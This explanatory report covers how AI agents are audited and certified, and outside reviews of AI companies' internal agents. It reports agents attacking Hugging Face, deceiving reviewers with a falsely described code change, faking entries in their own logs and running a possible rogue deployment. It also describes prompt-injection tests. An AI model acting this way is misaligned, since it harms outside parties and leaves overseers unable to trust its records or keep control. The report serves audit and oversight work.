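The vendor describes its system and lists its controls. In a Type I examination, the accountants judge whether the controls were well designed on a given date. In a Type II examination, they also judge whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. They read documents, question staff and check samples. For example, they might pick 25 people who left the vendor and confirm that the vendor closed their accounts. A Type II report lists the tests and any exceptions. Customers usually receive the report, whichever type it is,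 under a confidentiality agreement.

The SOC 2 criteria are older than today's agents, and an examination doesn't normally include an attempt to trick an agent into paying a false invoice. KPMG, a Big Four accounting firm, says in a notice for a webcast on SOC reporting that forthcoming changes should bring the criteria up to date on AI.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. Organisations can be certified against it, and Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* stresses that the certification covers the management system, "not a model, not a product". The standard lists 38 controls, and each organisation declares which of them apply to it.

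The audit has two stages, according to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a certification body. Auditors first review the policies, scope, choice of controls, key roles and plans for treating risks. They then return to check whether staff have put the system into practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Customers can see the certificate and its scope but usually not the auditors' report. National accreditation bodies supervise the certification bodies, for which ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets extra requirements.

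AIUC-1 is the only one of the three written for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the vendor's controls, and AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate after reviewing the results.

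The audit firm Schellman was the first to receive that accreditation. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC's team looks for gaps in the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards.
2. The same team helps the vendor fix them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent, for example with prompt injections and attempts to provoke unsafe tool calls.
4. The outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

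Auditors can use production code, configuration and logs as evidence, according to Sensiba, another audit firm. Fin, which sells a certified customer-service agent, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate is valid for 12 months and that the vendor must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | AICPA | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | AIUC |
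| Who assesses | Independent accounting firms | Accredited certification bodies | Auditors accredited by AIUC, with AIUC running the tests |
| Subject | Controls over a system the vendor describes | The organisation's management of AI | A particular agent |
| Evidence | Documents, interviews, samples of records | Documents, interviews, samples of practice | Documents, code, logs and live attacks |
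| Period | Usually 3 to 12 months in the past | Three years, with yearly checks | One year, with tests at least every quarter |
| What a customer can get | Opinion, tests and exceptions | Certificate and its scope | Certificate, plus the audit report and test results if the vendor shares them |

### What AIUC-1 requires for permissions

The AIUC-1 requirements of 15 July 2026, which AIUC attached to its response, list some controls that a vendor should have and others that it may have. A vendor should limit the agent's data access to what the task needs, restrict its tool calls to approved functions, cap its transactions and log every call. Outside experts should test at least every three months whether the agent can take unauthorised actions. The vendor should also name a person who approves each kind of important change, such as a new model or the removal of a guardrail.

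Several of the controls that matter most for ownership are optional, including a unique identity for each agent, human approval for sensitive actions, and safeguards against an agent silently inheriting another agent's greater permissions. Threat modelling appears only as an example within an optional control. The standard calls for a list of risk categories with severity levels, but such a list would not show how a supplier's invoice could lead to a leaked contract.

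A procurement agent that shares an account with payroll, pays without human approval and has no threat model might therefore still earn a certificate. AIUC was stricter in its advice to the Financial Stability Board. It said every agent in an assessment should have a unique identity, and staff should be able to pause the agent and should test whether the pause works. AIUC-1 makes real-time intervention optional, although it requires plans for handling failures and gives the ability to freeze the system as an example of what they can include. A customer who cares about these controls has to check the audit report for each one.

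### The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint assurance certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for agents. The SOC 2 part provides an accountant's opinion on the vendor's general controls, and the AIUC-1 part tests the agent with attacks at least quarterly.

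The combination makes sense because each scheme can catch problems the other would miss. If an engineer leaves the procurement agent's vendor in May but keeps a working login, and uses it in June to change the agent's instructions, an attack test from April would not reveal the problem, but a SOC 2 audit that samples departed staff might. An attack test might reveal that an agent emails contracts to anyone who hides a request in an invoice, which a check of the vendor's staff records would not.

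The two parts may not cover the same agent or the same version of it. A SOC 2 Type II report covers a period that has ended, while an attack test covers the version running on the day of the test. If the accountants examined January to June, the vendor replaced the model in July, and AIUC tested the new model in September, the accountants' work on change control would not include that replacement. The buyer should check that both parts name the same agent and that their dates overlap.

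Quarterly retesting improves on an annual audit, but an agent can change much more often. A vendor that updates its agent every two weeks releases about 26 versions a year, and quarterly tests would cover four of them.

Calling the package "comprehensive" is also an overstatement. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should "inform, and never substitute for, institutional and supervisory judgment". In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to check that a vendor with AIUC-1 also holds ISO/IEC 42001, because either one alone gives an incomplete picture of the vendor's governance. SOC 2 covers some of the same topics but is not a standard for managing AI.

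### An audit scope for the procurement agent

Suppose the company buys its procurement agent from a software vendor and then commissions an audit of the agent as it runs in the company's own systems. The audit scope below is illustrative and draws on AIUC's list of what an agent assessment should include.

| Part of the scope | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|
| Agent | procurement-agent-01, its instructions, harness and memory, and the exact version of its model |
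| Tools | Contract repository, purchasing mailbox, accounting system, and the tool that extracts text from invoices |
| Permissions | The three entries in the permission register and the settings that enforce them |
| People | The business owner, both technical owners, and the staff who can stop the agent |
| Period | 1 October 2026 to 31 March 2027 |
| Documents | The register, the threat model, and the approval for each change |
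| Samples | 60 payments and 60 supplier emails, each traced to the employee who asked for it |
| Report | Every test and failure, the fixes and retests, the remaining risks, and anything left out |

Documents and samples would not show how the agent behaves under attack, so the auditor also runs live tests on a copy with dummy contracts and dummy money:

- A junior buyer with a $5,000 limit asks the agent to pay a $60,000 invoice.
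- A current supplier sends an invoice with a new bank account.
- An invoice contains a hidden request for another supplier's contract.
- A supplier sends an invoice that the company has already paid.
- A technical owner removes the agent's payment role while it is working, and the auditor times how long payments continue.

The company should write down what counts as a pass before the auditor starts. For the last test, it might decide that no payment may go through more than 60 seconds after the owner removes the role. Otherwise, a vendor could see that payments continued for ten minutes and call that a success.

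AIUC's response gives a similar example of an agent attempting an unauthorised refund. The auditor checks the tool's settings, the transaction limits and the call records, while a tester tries to make the agent exceed its authority. AIUC leaves the final decision with the institution that uses the agent. For the procurement agent, the auditor could report that a hidden request succeeded twice in 200 attempts, but the head of purchasing would still have to decide, within the committee's limits, whether to accept that risk.

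### What usually falls outside

A vendor's own certificate normally covers much less than this. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to certify. If a certificate refers only to "the agent" and doesn't list versions or tools, it may not cover the version or tools the customer uses.

The underlying model is usually outside the audit's scope, because the vendor rents it from an AI developer. Under SOC 2, a vendor can "carve out" a supplier, which means the accountants don't examine that supplier's controls. Under AIUC-1, the vendor is expected to check its model provider's data handling, security and compliance, but the auditor examines those checks, not the provider. Tests of the whole agent do cover the model, but only the version in use at the time.

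Certificates also commonly omit other vendors' tools. In the procurement agent's threat model, the path to an inflated invoice begins with a compromised text-extraction tool. If another firm supplies that tool and the certificate excludes it, the auditor could report no problems without having examined the first step of that path.

A vendor's audit also excludes the customer's settings, since the vendor can't control them. SOC 2 reports therefore list what customers must do themselves, such as reviewing who has access. If the procurement agent's vendor assumes that each customer sets a sensible payment limit, and the company sets one far too high, the auditor's opinion is still correct but doesn't protect the company from excessive payments.

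Changes made after the test are the hardest to handle. AIUC wants agents reassessed after much the same events that trigger a new threat model, and also after changes to transaction or approval limits. It recommends retesting only the affected parts if the institution can show that the change did not affect the rest. If the company raised the procurement agent's payment limit, the auditor could repeat the payment tests without reviewing the email controls again. Replacing the agent's AI model would require far more work, because it could change how the agent responds to every document.

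### What a clean test proves

An agent that passes every test can still fail in use, and the number of tests limits what anyone can conclude. Suppose the agent fails each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which a clean result would have a 5% chance of happening. At any higher rate, that chance would be smaller. When n is large, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

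With 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. An agent that takes 50,000 actions a year could therefore fail up to 150 times a year and still be consistent with that test result. If each failure were a duplicate payment of $2,000, they would total $300,000.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that could still occur in 50,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
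| 60 | 5% | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate might be zero. But as the first row shows, the auditor's sample of 60 payments can prove little about rare mistakes. Samples are better at finding a control that fails regularly.

The formula can be hard to apply to a real certificate. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its agent platform, aIQ Capture, had earned AIUC-1 after more than 900 technical tests. If all 900 had been clean, independent trials of the same kind, the upper bound would be 0.33%. But the tests covered several kinds of problem, including false statements, unsafe content and prompt injection. If 150 of them were prompt injections, the bound for prompt injection would be 2%.

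KPMG's Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the tests identified no critical or major vulnerabilities, but they may have found minor ones. A single failure in 1,000 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

A customer therefore needs to know how many trials of each kind the tester ran, how many the agent failed, and what counted as a failure. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) warns that even technically rigorous evaluations can offer little insight if they are reported selectively or obscurely. The trials also have to be independent. If a tester takes ten attacks and rewords each one 100 times, the result is closer to ten independent trials than to a thousand.

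The formula overstates how many tests some controls need. Testing the model's behaviour requires thousands of trials, but an accounting system that compares a payment with a fixed limit makes the same decision each time, so an auditor can learn a lot from a few tests just below and just above the limit.

### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The 3/n rule also assumes that the agent will face the same mix of situations in use as in testing. That may be roughly true of ordinary invoices, but an attacker looks for inputs that the testers missed.

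Suppose one wording in a million makes the procurement agent send out a contract. A thousand random trials would have only a 0.1% chance of including that wording, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and succeed nearly every time. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, persistent attackers eventually got past even the most resistant model in some scenarios.

Quarterly tests help most if the testers change their attacks. If a vendor fixes the agent's response to 50 attacks and AIUC then repeats the same 50, a pass shows little about how the agent would handle a new one. The customer could ask what share of the latest tests was new, and whether the testers could keep trying after seeing the agent's replies.

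### Records that machines produce

Auditors usually check a sample of records because nobody can read them all by hand. They also have to trust that the vendor's logs are complete. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a standard meant to provide stronger evidence.

*Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) describes the record TRACE produces as a tamper-resistant receipt for an agent's activity. The agent runs in a protected part of a computer, where the processor encrypts the memory so that even the cloud company's administrators can't read it. The hardware backs a cryptographic record of the software that ran, the policies that applied, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. An auditor can check this record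 without trusting the vendor, and anchoring it in a public-style ledger makes later changes easier to spot.

In the procurement agent's audit, the auditor could check the receipts for the whole six months instead of asking the vendor which model version was running in February. The receipts would also show if someone had quietly switched off the rule about competing suppliers, provided that rule was among the policies recorded.

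The receipts do not show whether the policies were good. If the policy allows payments of up to $100,000, TRACE could produce a perfect record of the agent paying a fraudulent $50,000 invoice. An auditor also can't use TRACE to check whether the goods arrived or whether the head of purchasing read the request before approving it.

OPAQUE developed the TRACE standard with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others, and sells the kind of protected computing it relies on. The company cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to adopt TRACE, arguing that documented policies don't prove which controls stayed in force. That is correct, but a better record would not have closed the route through Artifactory. TRACE's software library had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which suggests developer interest but doesn't show how many companies use it for audits.

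AIUC also prefers records of actions to a model's account of its reasoning, because the reasoning a model displays may not match how it reached its decision. It wants auditors to have records of the agent's inputs, tool calls, permissions and human approvals, and to treat any explanation from the model as unverified.

Audit firms are starting to use agents themselves. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for them, announced in May that its agents had earned AIUC-1 certification after an audit by Schellman. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, has issued principles for certification bodies that use AI, but these add no new requirements (*The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, 2025). An auditor's agent could follow the same hidden instruction as the procurement agent, so a person should check at least some of the original records.

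### Who profits from a certificate

Under all three schemes, the vendor chooses and pays its assessor, so an assessor known to be strict may lose business. Zeltser notes that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Outside reviewers of AI companies face a similar problem.

AIUC has more roles than the other standard-setters. It writes AIUC-1, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous.

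In the process Schellman describes, AIUC's team helps the vendor fix its weaknesses before AIUC tests the agent, which creates another conflict of interest. Under the ISO rules, a certification body may not sell advice on a management system it certifies. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, not a consultant. That protects its part of the work from this conflict, but AIUC still runs the tests and makes the final decision on the certificate.

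AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with guests from AIUC and Schellman, also argues that the tester has "skin in the game". It adds that vendors can't turn the certificate into a formality, since an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or it doesn't.

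This argument is serious because an ordinary auditor may lose little if a client's agent later causes harm, while an insurer has to pay. But its strength depends on who bears the loss. According to *AIUC-1 Explained* by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's business and doesn't carry the full risk itself. Suppose AIUC earned 15% on a $100,000 premium and the agent then caused a $2 million loss. The partner would pay most or all of the claim, while AIUC might keep its $15,000. AIUC could still lose the partnership over a bad record, but that penalty is weaker and slower than paying the claim. The pass mark doesn't remove this concern, because AIUC also decides how hard the tests are.

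Other organisations have overlapping interests too. When KPMG announced its own certificate, it said it would join the consortium that helps shape AIUC-1. The Cloud Security Alliance contributed to the standard and now lists AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry. The AICPA represents accountants who stand to earn fees from the joint offering. These interests don't make any particular certificate wrong, and standards need input from the people who will use them. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could create false confidence.

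Separating the roles would be better than disclosure. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that current approaches to AI audit standards are insufficient and can be harmful, and calls for dedicated boards to oversee them. Even a smaller step would help for AIUC-1, such as having the technical tests run by a firm that receives no share of the insurance or certification fees.

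### Whether certified agents have fewer incidents

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of incidents between certified and uncertified agents. AIUC-1 is too new to have a long record. BlackLine, a finance software company whose product is more like the procurement agent than most, earned its certificate only in November (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026).

Comparing incident counts for certified and uncertified agents would not show whether certification reduces incidents. Careful vendors may be more likely to seek a certificate, so their agents could have fewer incidents even if the audit changed nothing. Certified vendors may also look harder for incidents and report more of them. A fair study would compare similar agents, count how many actions each took, and use one definition of an incident.

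A study of whether certification reduces serious incidents would also need many agents. If 5% of uncertified agents had a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 certified and 900 uncertified agents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AIUC and its insurance partner are well placed to collect the claims data. AIUC has also asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common way of classifying incidents and near misses, which would make such a study easier.

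The value of certification therefore depends on what the assessors examine. For an agent that can spend money, a recent test of the right version is worth having, especially if it led the vendor to fix real faults. Tahirkheli of KPMG advises companies to match testing to an agent's purpose, authority and access, and says that not every agent needs an independent certificate. An agent that only sorts incoming invoices probably doesn't need one if it can't pay them.

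## Outside reviews of AI companies' own agents

AI companies also run agents that they don't sell, which write code, take tests and do research inside the company. These agents often use models that the public can't get, so product certificates don't cover them. An outsider can test a released model without the developer's permission. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, lists 15 reports in which METR tested what models could do. Three of them, all on Chinese models, involved no cooperation from the developer. Reviewers of internal agents, however, see only what the company agrees to show them.

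### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their findings and the terms they worked under. The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

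METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the review. METR would find out which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the security test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The period under review ended on 13 July, before the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems.

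The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but contains little about who should have stopped them. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's account to learn whether it had assigned clear owners to the agents' permissions.

The investigators' main evidence was a copy of the agents' message board and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators received this evidence in stages.

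| Visit | Records available | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Nothing with much confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts and the message board | The main kinds of activity, and that most of the relevant transcripts were missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | A nearly complete sequence of events |

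METR found the gap by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much broader set of transcripts. In a second check of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action and believed it had found the source of six more. One miss in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the share of messages that can't be traced, which fits METR's estimate that the new set included the agents behind well over 95% of the messages.

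Any auditor could copy this check. For the procurement agent, the auditor should pick 60 payments from the accounting system and look for each one in the agent's log. Picking payments from the log would not reveal any that were missing from it.

### What the investigators could not do

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but they could not rerun it in the same situation with one fact changed, as the UK AI Security Institute's researchers later did with Mythos 5. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could request data, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

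The transcripts were too long for people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read, so three people reading ten hours a day for six days could have finished fewer than four transcripts of that length. The investigators used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and these produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand but often had to rely on the agents' findings without verifying them.

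GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for analysing the transcripts because about 5% of the attacking agents had also run on it. METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The agent analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

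The analysis agents also made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. It argues, correctly, that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI. But more time, or a second reading by another company's model, would have made the investigators less dependent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

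The records were also open to doubt. On the third visit, METR learned that agents had faked some entries in their own transcripts by running one command while appearing to run another. More than 7% of the transcripts contained such entries. The fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but better ones might have left no trace. This is a good reason to keep the authoritative record of the procurement agent's payments in a system the agent can't change.

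### Who controlled the published report

METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR could tell readers when it thought OpenAI had removed something important, and it stated that OpenAI had not done so except in cases noted in the text.

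The investigators also admit that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their choices about wording and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

OpenAI had the right to redact the report, but it evidently didn't remove everything embarrassing. METR still reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It also reported searching for agents that tried to warn a human and finding a few that briefly considered it but none that tried. However, readers can't judge the redactions for themselves, and METR needs OpenAI's consent to investigate the next incident.

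METR wants investigations to go further than this one did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation would also examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months, and a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner.

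### The Frontier Risk Report

Earlier in the year, METR had obtained access to four companies without an incident to investigate. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies let METR test their most capable internal models, with access to the models' written reasoning. They also described their monitoring and shared other non-public information, such as how their staff used the models. METR also drew on incidents that companies had reported to it privately.

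Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages. METR said the companies could approve which of their non-public evidence appeared in public. Approving evidence is different from approving conclusions, but a company can still make a conclusion look poorly supported by withholding the strongest evidence for it.

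METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could hide a large one from a company actively investigating, or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

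The exercise covered February and March. OpenAI's staff first saw agents using an improvised message board in late May, so even a perfect review of those two months could have missed it. METR ran another exercise between August and October. Repeating the review seems more useful than producing one very thorough report. METR has also reviewed some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found weaknesses.

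### Four levels of assurance

An outside "review" of an AI company could mean three weeks of sending questions to a model or three years of reading internal messages. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

| Level | Time | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
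| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Differences between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the systems' inner workings, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and selective reporting of tests | Problems in areas nobody sampled; long-running concealment |
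| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

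The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements. At AAL-2, they rely mostly on evidence they have examined themselves, but assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-4 audit should be reliable even if the company has plenty of money and a strong motive to cheat.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments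 began soon.

The scale predates both of METR's reviews, so placing them on it takes some judgement. The OpenAI investigation is closest to AAL-1, because it took a few weeks and covered one incident. It went deeper in some respects, with unredacted transcripts, interviews and METR's own check for missing data, which are more typical of AAL-2. But an AAL-1 auditor can normally query the system under review, and METR could not query the main model. METR also had to accept OpenAI's word that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July.

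The Frontier Risk Report comes closer to AAL-2. METR looked at how each company used and monitored agents across the company, and at past incidents, instead of testing one product. METR's summary of the project focuses on those subjects, but an AAL-2 audit would also examine records of who approved each release and whether staff followed the rules.

METR exceeds the funding requirement for its level. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to be paid by someone other than the company only at AAL-3 and above, but METR accepts no payment. The free credits it receives are worth something, but OpenAI's control over access and publication probably limited its independence more.

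To help with reviews that go out of date, the paper also proposes that each finding list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for daily changes.

The paper's many contributors include people from METR and AIUC, which would both have more work if companies adopted its scale. The scale is still useful because it requires auditors to state what they haven't checked.

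### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised to let outsiders assess their controls. President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the two-page document calls for four layers of control over the most advanced models:

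1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. Companies should also make sure that models don't hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

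The structure resembles the three lines model, except that it always requires an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

There is a reasonable case for the agreement. The companies could start without waiting for Congress, and the first layer applies to models still in training, which a rule about released products might not cover. The fourth layer lets auditors go to directors if managers dislike their findings. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the document leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

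The third layer is the vaguest. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls, agree a narrow scope and publish a favourable report, and it would have kept the same promise as a developer that commissioned a far more demanding review. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the assessors' work.

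Desai runs the audit firm Schellman, which sells this kind of service, as the article discloses. Rules that favoured accredited firms would probably bring Schellman business and might exclude research groups such as METR. The objection is still correct, and Desai concedes that neither auditors nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, a three-week AAL-1 audit and a multi-year AAL-3 audit could both satisfy the third layer. METR's investigation at OpenAI might not satisfy it, despite its depth, because the effectiveness of the company's safeguards was out of scope.

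*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline makes the promise harder to forget, but it also gives companies a reason to choose whichever auditor is available quickly and asks for the least access, unless somebody defines an acceptable audit first.

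### The dismissed researchers

An outside reviewer also needs employees who feel free to answer questions. In August, METR found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming. By October, OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part. It said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, but did not publicly specify what each person had done.

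The researchers deny mishandling information. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports that Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on ensuring AI systems can still be monitored, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

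Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public statements. A company may have good reason to punish a leak, since material about its models could help competitors or be misused. Someone can also break a confidentiality rule while honestly trying to help an evaluator, so both accounts could be partly true. Both sides also have an interest in defending themselves, since OpenAI's decision and the researchers' reputations are in question.

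Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors, but monitors will learn less if staff are unsure what they may tell them. Brundage and colleagues recommend written agreements on what auditors may examine and how they may use it, a quick way to resolve disputes, and protected channels for whistleblowers. A company commissioning an audit of its procurement agent could do much of this on one page by listing the staff the auditor may question, naming someone to decide within a day whether a document is too sensitive to share, and promising not to punish anyone for an honest answer given within those rules.

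### What Congress is considering

Companies can withdraw from voluntary reviews, so some members of Congress want to make outside checks compulsory. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to undergo outside audits and report incidents.

Hashim and colleagues compare three more ambitious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

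| Proposal | Status | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from three House members | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill from Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill from Lori Trahan | The regulator would arrange evaluations, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |

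A company can decline to invite METR back, but it could not do this with a government evaluator. However, the government would need enough people who understand the newest models. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, with a non-profit body to set standards for them and remove the accreditation of bad ones. They base this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets.

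When a check applies matters as much as who performs it. OpenAI told METR that the main model in the July attack was a research model it did not intend to release as a product, so a rule that applied only before release would not have covered it. Evaluators inside the company might have seen the model in use, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after the draft became law.
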